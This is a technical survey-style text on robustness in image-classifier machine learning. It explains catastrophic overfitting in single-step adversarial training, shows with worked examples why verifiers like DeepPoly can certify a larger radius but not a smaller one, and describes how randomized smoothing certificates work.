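Judged by FGSM alone, the network with no robustness at all looks nearly twice as robust as any other in the table.

To see whether smaller changes were responsible, Kim and colleagues defined a measure called distortion. Among images that the network classifies correctly both before the attack and after a full FGSM step, distortion is the share that the network misclassifies after some shorter step in the same direction. They estimated it by testing 100 step lengths per image. At ε = 8/255, neighbouring lengths differ by only 0.08 of a brightness level, so the test would miss only very narrow ranges of misclassified lengths.

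The effect, which Kim and colleagues call decision boundary distortion, appeared at epoch 22, disappeared while the network was robust again, and returned with the final collapse. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed it. Kim and colleagues also observed that the average pixel change made by PGD shrinks after the collapse, and they read this as further evidence that small perturbations are enough to flip a prediction. This is weaker evidence than the distortion measure, because the average change can shrink while the largest one, which determines the ℓ∞ size, stays at ε.

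A distorted interval may belong to a region that reaches the sphere in a direction the FGSM step doesn't take, like the strip in the two-input example, rather than to an enclosed region. The distortion measure covers only one line through the 3,072-dimensional ball. For many images, a shorter step along this line flips the prediction when the full step does not. It is unknown whether any of those images was robust on the whole sphere, but it seems unlikely.

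Nobody had certified any of these networks at 8/255, and no sound verifier could have certified a network at that radius on an image where PGD finds an adversarial example within it. The collapsed networks are therefore consistent with the subset proof.

### Choosing a step size for each image

If the problem comes from always training on full-length perturbations, varying the length should help. Kim and colleagues propose computing the usual attack direction and then testing a few evenly spaced points along it, called checkpoints. Three checkpoints, for example, lie at one third, two thirds and the full length. If the network already misclassifies the original image, it trains on that image. Otherwise, it trains on the first checkpoint it gets wrong, or on the full-length example if it gets them all right.

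The method prevented the collapse in all the reported experiments and increased training time by about 20 per cent. It raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.1 to 33.9 per cent. Seven-step PGD training reached 40.5 per cent but took almost three times as long.

Early in training the network gets most images wrong, so the chosen perturbations are small, and they grow as the network improves. The benefit might therefore have come just from starting with small perturbations. To test this, another network was trained with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, but with that size applied to every image. It collapsed, which suggests that the size has to be chosen separately for each image.

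Removing the distorted intervals is not enough to restore robustness, as a case in Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) shows. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with GradAlign collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89 its distortion had dropped back to zero, but its accuracy under PGD was still close to zero. Adversarial examples remained in the ball but no longer lay along the FGSM direction.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found an earlier sign that networks can adapt to FGSM itself. They trained Inception v3, a large network, on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacked half the images in each training batch. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy was higher on images attacked at ε = 8 brightness steps (88.7 per cent) than on clean images (76.6 per cent).

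| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the 12-point rise in accuracy under attack to the true label y in the FGSM formula. The perturbation is a simple function of the label, and a network that has seen enough of these patterns can learn to recognise them. They call this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

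The other row of the table supports this account. That attack pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely, so it never uses the true label, and the gain in accuracy disappears. The gain also disappears under iterative attacks, probably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues advise against measuring robustness with attacks that use the true label, and suggest using the network's own prediction instead.

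Label leaking and enclosed regions can both make a full-size attack look harmless, but for different reasons. In label leaking, the attack adds information to the image that can turn a wrong answer into a right one. This does not show how the network classifies the inputs in between. An enclosed region depends on where the labels lie around x. The one-input network has such a region, although its construction used no attack or true label.

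Results from Kim and colleagues help separate the two effects in the collapsed CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was higher under FGSM (95.1 per cent) than on clean images, which looks like leaking. When they attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 84.4 per cent, almost exactly its clean accuracy. (The other networks' accuracy hardly changed under this rule, so the images left out evidently still count as errors.) About 11 points of the original FGSM accuracy therefore came from images that the attack had corrected. Nearly all the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack stayed correctly classified under the full FGSM step, and nearly none did under PGD, so the corrected images can't account for the gap between the two attacks.

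The two effects may still share a cause. A network that recognises the full-size FGSM pattern might not recognise the same pattern at a fifth of its strength. It would then classify x′ correctly but misclassify an image partway to x′, producing a distorted interval.

Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They recommend drawing ε at random for each training example, and had their best results with a bell-shaped distribution between 0 and 16 in which small values are most common. This exposes the network to shorter steps, as Kim and colleagues' checkpoints do.

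Training with random perturbation sizes doesn't protect against perturbations in other directions. One network, apparently trained this way, was 74.5 per cent accurate against the one-step attack towards the least likely class at ε = 8. Against the iterative version of that attack at the same ε, a network trained by this method was 3.0 per cent accurate, compared with 1.8 per cent for a network without adversarial training.

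### How the boundary changes during a collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured its accuracy at different lengths of the FGSM step. At epochs 12 and 13, before catastrophic overfitting, longer steps reduced accuracy more. At epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20 per cent of the full step length, or 1.6/255, and rose at longer steps. Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed a new decision boundary across the FGSM direction, beyond which the model predicted the correct label.

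They then retrained the network from epoch 12 and evaluated it batch by batch. It was robust for the first 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, accuracy under PGD fell to zero while accuracy rose at all the FGSM lengths they tested, so for a while no step in the FGSM direction did much harm. The 20 per cent step became more damaging than the full one only after that.

In this run, the network lost its robustness before short steps became more harmful than long ones, which is some evidence against the idea that boundary distortion causes the collapse. It doesn't rule that out, because Kim and colleagues counted an image as distorted if any of 100 step lengths fooled the network, and this could happen before average accuracy at one particular length fell. But it is at least as plausible that the inversion is a late effect of the collapse.

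Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found catastrophic overfitting without inversion. They trained a network on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the image just beyond it, so the length of the perturbation varies between images. The network began to collapse at about epoch 36 and had lost all its robustness by about epoch 65, but longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout. The attack failed because its perturbations had become too short. Since catastrophic overfitting also happens with a variable step length, a fixed step length can't be its whole cause.

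The risk of collapse depends on the training radius. Collapse appeared above 5/255 with plain FGSM, and above 8/255 with a random start and a step of length ε. Leaving out the clipping step raised this threshold to 11/255, and at 8/255 it increased accuracy under PGD from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent. Without clipping, some training perturbations are larger than ε, while the remedy of Kim and colleagues makes many of them smaller. Both changes help, which suggests that variety in the perturbations may matter as much as their size.

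### Is the failure now understood and prevented?

Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which focus on different parts of the process. The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* examines the training examples. The attack lowers the loss on a few of them, and these abnormal examples appear before the collapse, when the classifier is only slightly distorted. The thesis presents a training penalty that discourages them.

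*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that during the collapse the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. On this view the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger, which is close to the old idea of label leaking.

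Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports a plain FGSM run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within a single epoch. Pan compared the network's weights during such a collapse with their running average, which stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but destroyed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. The loss therefore does little to push the weights back. This explains well why networks seldom recover, but less well why the drift begins.

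Each of these explanations may be right about the part of the process it covers, but none yet reliably predicts which runs will collapse. Pan found no consistent warning in statistics recorded once per epoch. More frequent measurements did show the FGSM and PGD directions diverging, but only 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

Researchers have made more progress in preventing the problem than in explaining it. *SORA* (2026) sorts most of the remedies into those that add randomness, add penalty terms or vary the step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty methods using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack in well under half the training time of the best multi-step method, which reached 50.5 per cent.

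Other methods were much less dependable. One averaged 32 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. Another scored 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 but only 10 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, where multi-step training reached 20 per cent.

The benchmark can also hide a collapse in training, because Pan and Yao report the version of the network from each run that did best under PGD on held-out images, and that version may come from an early epoch. Plain FGSM training scores 37 per cent in their comparison, although Pan saw it collapse under the same protocol at epochs 19 to 21 with each of three random seeds. Picking the best version is still sensible for someone who only needs one robust network.

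Pan's fix lets the drift happen and then reverses it. The program checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, replaces the weights with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this guard, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the guard was 50.5 per cent. Pan acknowledges that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53 per cent. Raising the threshold to 10 points made the program react one epoch too late on one seed, and accuracy ended at 8 per cent. In another collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the guard would not have triggered.

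## Do verifiers that certify a large radius also certify smaller ones?

A verifier that certifies a large radius does not always certify smaller ones. A network that is robust at radius 1.15 is also robust at 1.0, but a sound verifier can certify the larger ball and return "unknown" for the smaller one. This can happen because certification depends on how good a bound the verifier finds, as well as on whether the network is robust.

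Let M(ε) be the smallest margin in the ball of radius ε around x, and let B(ε) be the lower bound on it that a verifier computes. M(ε) can't rise as the ball grows, but B(ε) can, because soundness requires only that B(ε) ≤ M(ε) at each radius. B can therefore be negative at one radius and positive at a larger one. Whether this happens depends on the method.

### Exact search

A complete verifier for a ReLU network considers both cases for every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. Given enough time, it determines whether the network is robust on that ball. Robustness on a ball implies robustness on every smaller ball with the same center, so a complete verifier that certifies one radius will also certify any smaller one if it has time to finish. Complete verification can be very slow, though. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take several hours to check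 one input of a network with 300 hidden neurons (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*).

In practice, people run verifiers with a time limit. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran αβ-CROWN, a winner of the VNN-COMP contest, on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It proved 364, refuted 7 and left 129 undecided. For one MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, it left 47 of 100 problems undecided.

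A smaller ball is usually quicker to check, because fewer ReLU inputs can change sign inside it. But verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which ReLU to consider first, and a poor choice at the smaller radius can add more time than the extra ReLUs do at the larger one. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore finish at one radius and time out at a smaller one. If it has already certified the larger ball, the time-out wastes computing time, but the smaller ball is still certified because the larger one contains it.

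### Lipschitz bounds

A function m has Lipschitz constant L if |m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so L limits how steeply the function can rise or fall. If m is the margin, every input y within ε of x satisfies

m(y) ≥ m(x) − Lε.

The right-hand side, m(x) − Lε, is positive whenever ε < m(x)/L, so the certified radius is the margin divided by the slope bound. Because m(x) − Lε falls as ε grows, a Lipschitz certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller radius. The two-pixel certificate is a Lipschitz certificate with a margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2 slope of 5, so its limit is 0.1.

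For a linear classifier this limit is exact, but for a network it can be far too conservative. The three-ReLU network with a bump has a margin of 1 at x = 0, and its margin never changes faster than L = 15 per unit, so the certificate reaches a radius of 1/15, or about 0.067. The critical radius is much larger, about 0.37, because the margin is flat near x, but L has to hold everywhere, including on the sides of the bump. People often can't compute the steepest slope of a large network, so they multiply slope bounds for the separate layers instead. For the three-ReLU network, that gives L = 60 and a radius of about 0.017.

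A verifier can also use a slope bound that holds only inside the ball. The steepest slope in a ball never decreases as the ball grows, so a verifier that uses its exact value and certifies one radius also certifies every smaller one. A verifier that uses an upper bound on that slope keeps this guarantee only if the bound never increases as the ball shrinks.

### Interval bound propagation

A verifier can track the range of values that each neuron can take, instead of using one slope for the whole network. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) shows that the tightest ranges give sharper bounds than a Lipschitz constant. Computing the tightest ranges exactly is as hard as exact verification. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes looser ranges and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

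Suppose the values v entering a linear layer have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r. The outputs Wv + b then have ranges with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU layer, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the margin, and IBP certifies the ball if the lower end is positive.

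Interval bound propagation (IBP), the crude verifier that failed on the margin 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), does certify this margin at smaller radii. Let s be the input, with x at s = 0. At radius 0.5, the first ReLU is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5. At radius 1, the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so the bound is −0.5. IBP certifies every radius below 0.75 and none above it, although every ball is safe because the true margin is never below 0.5.

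IBP can stop too early, but it can't fail and then succeed again at a larger radius, because it is inclusion isotonic. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define this property for a method F that turns a box of inputs into a box of possible outputs:

if X′ ⊆ X, then F(X′) ⊆ F(X).

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that when interval arithmetic is applied to a ReLU network, shrinking the input range gives an output range that lies inside the original one. Linear functions and ReLUs each have this property, and so does any chain of functions that have it. The lower bound on the margin is therefore at least as high for a smaller ball as for the larger ball that contains it.

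Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, prove the same thing for a growing ball by comparing the bounds at two radii layer by layer. At the larger radius, every upper bound is at least as high and every lower bound is at least as low. They also prove that the IBP bound on the margin is continuous in ε.

### How DeepPoly and CROWN bound a ReLU

IBP is loose because it treats neurons as if they were independent. Linear relaxation methods reduce this looseness by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier neurons, so that terms with the same input can partly cancel. The standard ones, DeepPoly and CROWN, were developed separately but are mathematically identical (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*). For the margin 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), DeepPoly's bound is 1.5 − ε, so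 it certifies radii up to 1.5, twice the largest radius IBP certifies.

Suppose a ReLU has an input v between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the output equals v, and if u ≤ 0 it is zero, so no approximation is necessary. If l < 0 < u the ReLU is unstable, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines:

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, with slope λ = 1 if u > |l| and λ = 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the lines, which is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 for slope 1.

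To bound the margin, DeepPoly writes it as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, which gives a linear expression in the layer before. It repeats this step until the expression is in terms of the input, where its smallest value over the ball is easy to compute.

Changing λ from 0 to 1 can change the bound abruptly. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. DeepPoly's bound is also 1 when w is zero or negative, but it drops almost to 0 when w is slightly positive, because u is then slightly larger than |l| and the slope λ becomes 1. They study how such jumps affect training, where they make it harder for gradient methods to improve the bound, and cite this as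 one reason why networks trained with tight relaxations often do worse than networks trained with IBP.

Boetius and colleagues use a similar example to show that CROWN isn't inclusion isotonic. For a single ReLU with inputs between −3 and 2, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound is 0. For inputs between −1 and 2, it sets the slope to 1, and the lower bound is −1, which is looser despite the smaller interval. With this slope rule, smaller input intervals therefore don't always give tighter CROWN relaxations, contrary to the claim in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023).

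This counterexample doesn't settle the question about radii, because the two intervals have different midpoints and so aren't balls around the same input. With balls around the same input x, a ReLU in the first hidden layer can't produce the effect. As the ball grows, the range of the ReLU's input widens equally on both sides of its value at x. If that value is positive, u is always larger than |l|, and if it is negative, u is always smaller, so the slope never changes. In later layers the range can widen more on one side than on the other, so a counterexample with balls needs at least two hidden layers.

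### A network certified at 1.15 but not at 1.0

The following network, constructed as an illustration, has one input, and x is at zero. For an input value t,

z = t − 0.05 + 2ReLU(t − 1.05)

m = 0.5 + ReLU(z) − 0.9z.

The terms t and −0.9z bypass the ReLUs. An ordinary layered network can carry them exactly through neurons that are always active. For example, ReLU(z + 10) − 10 equals z when z is at least −10.

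The margin m is 0.5 + 0.1z when z is positive and 0.5 + 0.9|z| when z is negative. It is therefore never below 0.5, so the network gives every input the same label.

At radius 1.0, t lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU outputs 0 over this whole range, so z lies between −1.05 and 0.95. The upper limit is closer to 0 than the lower limit, so DeepPoly uses slope 0 and replaces ReLU(z) with 0. This gives m ≥ 0.5 − 0.9z. The lowest value of this bound is −0.355, at z = 0.95, so the verifier returns "unknown".

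At radius 1.15, the first ReLU can reach 0.10, which raises the highest value of z to 1.15 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 1.30. The lowest value is −1.20, because DeepPoly uses slope 0 for the first ReLU. The upper limit is now larger in absolute value than the lower one, so DeepPoly uses slope 1 and replaces ReLU(z) with z. This gives m ≥ 0.5 + 0.1z, which has a minimum of 0.38 at z = −1.20, so the verifier certifies the ball.

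| Radius ε | Lowest z | Highest z | Slope | DeepPoly's bound on m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1.05 | −ε − 0.05 | ε − 0.05 | 0 | 0.545 − 0.9ε | certified up to about 0.605, then unknown |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | −ε − 0.05 | 3ε − 2.15 | 0 | 2.435 − 2.7ε | unknown |
| above 1.10 | −ε − 0.05 | 3ε − 2.15 | 1 | 0.495 − 0.1ε | certified up to 4.95 |

When ε is below 0.05, the second ReLU is off and the bound is exact. As ε passes 1.10, the bound jumps from −0.535 to 0.385. DeepPoly certifies radii up to about 0.605, fails between there and 1.10, and succeeds again from 1.10 to 4.95.

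The failure comes from how DeepPoly chooses the slope, since the network's margin is as safe between 0.605 and 1.10 as anywhere else. DeepPoly bases the choice on the area between two lines and ignores what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Here the output layer subtracts 0.9z. Replacing ReLU(z) with z would have cancelled this large negative term, but DeepPoly replaces ReLU(z) with 0, so the term remains.

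A gap like this can't extend down to radius zero if the margin at x is positive. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds lie inside those of a looser method that is inclusion isotonic, and that both sets of bounds approach the network's exact output as the box shrinks to a point. In the example, the looser method certifies every radius below about 0.26, so CROWN does too.

### Closing the gap

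Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for an unstable ReLU, as LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain. At radius 1.0, slope 0.9 gives

m ≥ 0.5 + 0.9z − 0.9z = 0.5,

which is exactly the true minimum. The slope doesn't have to be perfect either, since any value above about 0.374 certifies this ball.

α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps. In LeCates and Wu's implementation, the search starts from CROWN's own slopes. For the example this means starting at 0, and because the bound improves steadily as the slope rises towards 0.9, the search would close the gap easily. In a real network, it has to adjust many slopes together, and the problem isn't convex, so it can settle on a poor combination. If α-CROWN always found the best slopes, it would be monotone,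 because slopes that work for a large ball work at least as well for a smaller one. In practice nothing guarantees this.

A simpler remedy is to use the same slope for every unstable ReLU. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies two versions of this, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1, which use slopes 0 and 1. With a fixed slope, the lines around each ReLU only get tighter as its range shrinks, which also tightens the bound on the margin. Both versions are therefore monotone in the radius. Neither is always better than the other, but a verifier can run both and keep the better bound, which is also monotone.

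Baader and colleagues also describe the triangle relaxation, which keeps both lower lines, so the verifier no longer has to choose a slope. ReLU(z) has to be at least 0 and at least z. Finding the best bound requires solving a linear program, which is slower.

The table gives each method's lower bound on the margin in the example. The Lipschitz row uses the steepest slope the margin has anywhere, 0.9.

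| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.15 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lipschitz | 0.095 | −0.355 | −0.490 | −1.255 |
| IBP | 0.095 | −0.355 | −0.670 | −2.965 |
| DeepPoly | 0.095 | −0.355 | 0.380 | 0.295 |
| DeepPoly-1 | 0.445 | 0.395 | −0.060 | −0.315 |
| Slope 0.9 or triangle | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

DeepPoly does no better than IBP at radius 1.0 but much better at the larger radii, which makes its results non-monotone. IBP's results are monotone here because it continues to fail at the larger radii.

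DeepPoly-1 certifies radius 1.0 but fails above 1.05, where the first ReLU also becomes unstable. Slope 1 works well for the second ReLU, but for the first it gives a lower line far below zero. DeepPoly does better at these radii because it uses slope 0 for the first ReLU and slope 1 for the second.

A verifier can also certify radius 1.0 by splitting the ball and applying DeepPoly separately to inputs from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. On the left half, z is always negative, so the second ReLU outputs zero and the bound is 0.545. On the right half, z runs from −0.05 to 0.95, so DeepPoly uses slope 1 and the bound is 0.495. Both bounds are positive, which certifies the whole ball. Complete verifiers such as αβ-CROWN also combine quickly computed bounds with splitting, although they usually split on the sign of a ReLU's input.

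### Binary search when the verifier may return "unknown"

DeepPoly can certify this network at radius 2 in a single call, but an ordinary binary search for the largest certifiable radius between 0 and 2 never tests that value. The search tests 1.0 first, gets "unknown" and discards everything above it. It then certifies 0.5, fails at 0.75 and 0.625, certifies 0.5625, and converges to about 0.605.

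The reported radius is still valid, because the search only returns a radius at which the verifier produced a proof. But it is less than a third of the radius the same verifier could have certified. The result isn't an upper limit on robustness, since only an adversarial example can show that the network isn't robust beyond 0.605.

An "unknown" at a small radius does not invalidate a certificate at a larger one. If DeepPoly certifies radius 1.15, the ball of radius 1.0 is also safe because it lies inside the larger ball, even though DeepPoly returns "unknown" when run on the smaller ball directly.

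Testing the largest radius of interest first avoids the problem in this example, but not always. If the range is 0 to 6, DeepPoly also fails at 6, although it can certify a radius as large as 4.95. Testing a grid of radii and keeping the largest one certified is safer, but takes more verifier calls. For a monotone method, such as the two fixed-slope versions together, binary search finds the largest certifiable radius, but in this example that is only 1.05.

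Plots of certified accuracy need the same care. If someone runs DeepPoly once per image at each radius, the share of certified images can rise from one radius to the next. But an image certified at radius 1.15 also counts toward certified accuracy at radius 1.0, even if DeepPoly fails to certify it there. Recording the largest certified radius for each image removes the rise.

### Assuming monotonicity in training

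Ordinary certified training uses one radius for all images, which often greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Nurlanov and colleagues instead train on each image at the largest radius they can currently certify, up to a fixed limit. They need this radius for every training image at every step, so checking a fine grid of radii would take too much computation. If they can certify the image at the limit, they use the limit. Otherwise, they use a root-finding algorithm to find the radius at which the bound on the margin reaches zero.

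Their main theorem assumes that the bound is continuous and gets strictly worse as the radius grows, so it reaches zero at only one radius. They report that IBP bounds satisfy this in practice. With ReLUs, the bound isn't guaranteed to get strictly worse, because it can stay flat while a neuron remains off. Their appendix therefore gives a weaker version that requires only that the bound never improve as the radius grows. If the bound is zero over a whole interval of radii, the method takes the smallest. They prove that IBP meets this weaker condition, so the certified radius is well defined.

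The root-finder usually needs two to four iterations. With two iterations, a training step takes about 3.3 times as long as in ordinary IBP training, and the results are already good. On CIFAR-10, at 75 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, the method reached an average certified radius of 18 per cent of the 8.8/255 limit, compared with 9 per cent for the earlier method.

Replacing IBP with DeepPoly would break the assumption. In the example with a range from 0 to 6, DeepPoly's bound falls below zero twice, at about 0.605 and at 4.95, and a root-finder could return either radius. Both would be safe to use, but the training signal could depend on which one the algorithm found.

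### How often do bounds get worse in practice?

Ren and colleagues measured a related effect in αβ-CROWN. When the verifier can't certify a problem, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one part where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. It splits these parts again if necessary, producing a tree of subproblems. Each part covers fewer cases than the problem it came from, so the bound ought to improve at every split.

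Verifiers that certify a large radius often certify smaller ones too, but αβ-CROWN searches for new slopes after each split and sometimes finds worse ones, which can lower the bound. Ren and colleagues counted how often the bound fell on two MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. A path is a chain of subproblems from the original problem to the end of a branch, and a step is one move along it. The last column gives the share of falls where the next step raised the bound above its value before the fall.

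| Network | Paths without a fall | Steps without a fall | Falls recovered at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 98.1% | 99.8% | 69.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 72.3% | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 97.4% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The four-layer MNIST network looks much less monotone when measured by paths than by steps. Ren and colleagues suggest that a single fall near the start of the tree may be responsible, because every path through it counts as non-monotone. They also note that Planet, an older verifier, never shows such falls, because the set of possible outputs it computes after each split is a subset of the one it computed before.

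They used the nearly monotone pattern to save time. Their program jumps several splits ahead instead of splitting on one ReLU at a time, then searches the path for the point where the bound becomes positive. The faster of their two versions cut the average verification time by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the network, but on some problems it took up to 16.7 per cent longer than αβ-CROWN. A fall in the bound can cause extra work, but it doesn't make a proof invalid, because the program counts a subproblem as proved only when that subproblem's bound is positive.

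These counts come from splitting a problem rather than shrinking a ball, so they don't measure how often a verifier certifies one radius and fails at a smaller one. But the cause is similar, because in both cases the verifier chooses new slopes for a smaller problem. Falls occurred in at most 3.4 per cent of steps, so gaps between certified radii seem likely to be uncommon for αβ-CROWN too. Plain DeepPoly may behave differently, because it never adjusts its slopes or splits the problem after a bad choice.

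## What does a randomized smoothing certificate say about smaller perturbations?

Randomized smoothing certifies a whole ball around an input, so its certificates also cover every smaller perturbation. But they apply to a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that an ordinary base classifier predicts most often on noisy copies of the input. The base classifier itself may still change its label under a smaller perturbation. The certificates also depend on random sampling, so they hold only with a stated confidence, and a running system can return no prediction even inside the certified ball.

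The method's great advantage is that it works with any base classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it on full-size ImageNet photographs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), when no other certification method had worked at that scale.

### From noisy votes to a radius

The procedure has one main setting, the standard deviation σ of the noise, which is the same for every input. To certify an image x, the program goes through four steps:

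1. It makes 100 noisy copies of x by adding an independent Gaussian random number to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on each copy, and notes the most common answer, A.
2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for A.
3. It uses the count to compute a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy. The bound is too high with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.
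4. If p is above one half, it returns A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius R is measured in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose σ = 0.5 and A gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. Then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

This formula treats all the other classes as a single class with probability 1 − p. The general theorem uses a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If A has a probability of 45 per cent and no other class has more than 20 per cent, the general formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, while the two-class formula gives no positive radius.

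The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. A network trained only on clean images may do badly on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers with the same kind of noise.

### Why the guarantee weakens with distance

Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r, from x to x + δ. The noisy copies are then centered on x + δ, and the base classifier may return A for a smaller share of them. The proof gives a lower bound on that share.

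The worst possible base classifier answers A with probability p around x but as rarely as possible around x + δ. It therefore gives the other label to noisy images that are much more likely around x + δ than around x. When σ is the same at both points, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far the noisy image lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction, so the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

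For A to have a share of p around x, this boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the image by r towards it leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, which gives A a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Every other base classifier with a share of at least p around x does at least this well. The bound falls as r grows and reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is R. At any smaller distance A keeps its majority, so the smoothed classifier still returns A. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the bound is:

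| Distance r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share for A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The certificate does not cover perturbations larger than 1.16, and the smoothed classifier may or may not change its label under them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same shares at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ.

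The certified radius is exact for a linear two-class base classifier, because smoothing doesn't change its predictions. For the two-pixel image, σ = 0.5 gives p = Φ(0.2), or about 0.579, and a certified radius of 0.1, which equals the image's critical radius.

Cohen and colleagues also mention a later proof that connects this result to Lipschitz bounds. If P(x) is A's share at x, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. A certificate at one radius therefore holds at every smaller radius, for the same reason as any other Lipschitz certificate.

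### The base classifier can still flip

The one-input network with a bump gives the other label only between t = 11/30 (about 0.367) and t = 19/30. If we smooth it with σ = 0.5 at t = 0, about 12.9 per cent of the noisy copies land in that interval, so p is about 0.871 and the certified radius is about 0.565, ignoring sampling error.

| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier's label | original | original | other | original |
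| Actual share for the original label | 0.871 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.871 |
| Lowest share the bound allows | 0.871 | 0.736 | 0.552 | 0.192 |
| Smoothed classifier's label | original | original | original | original |

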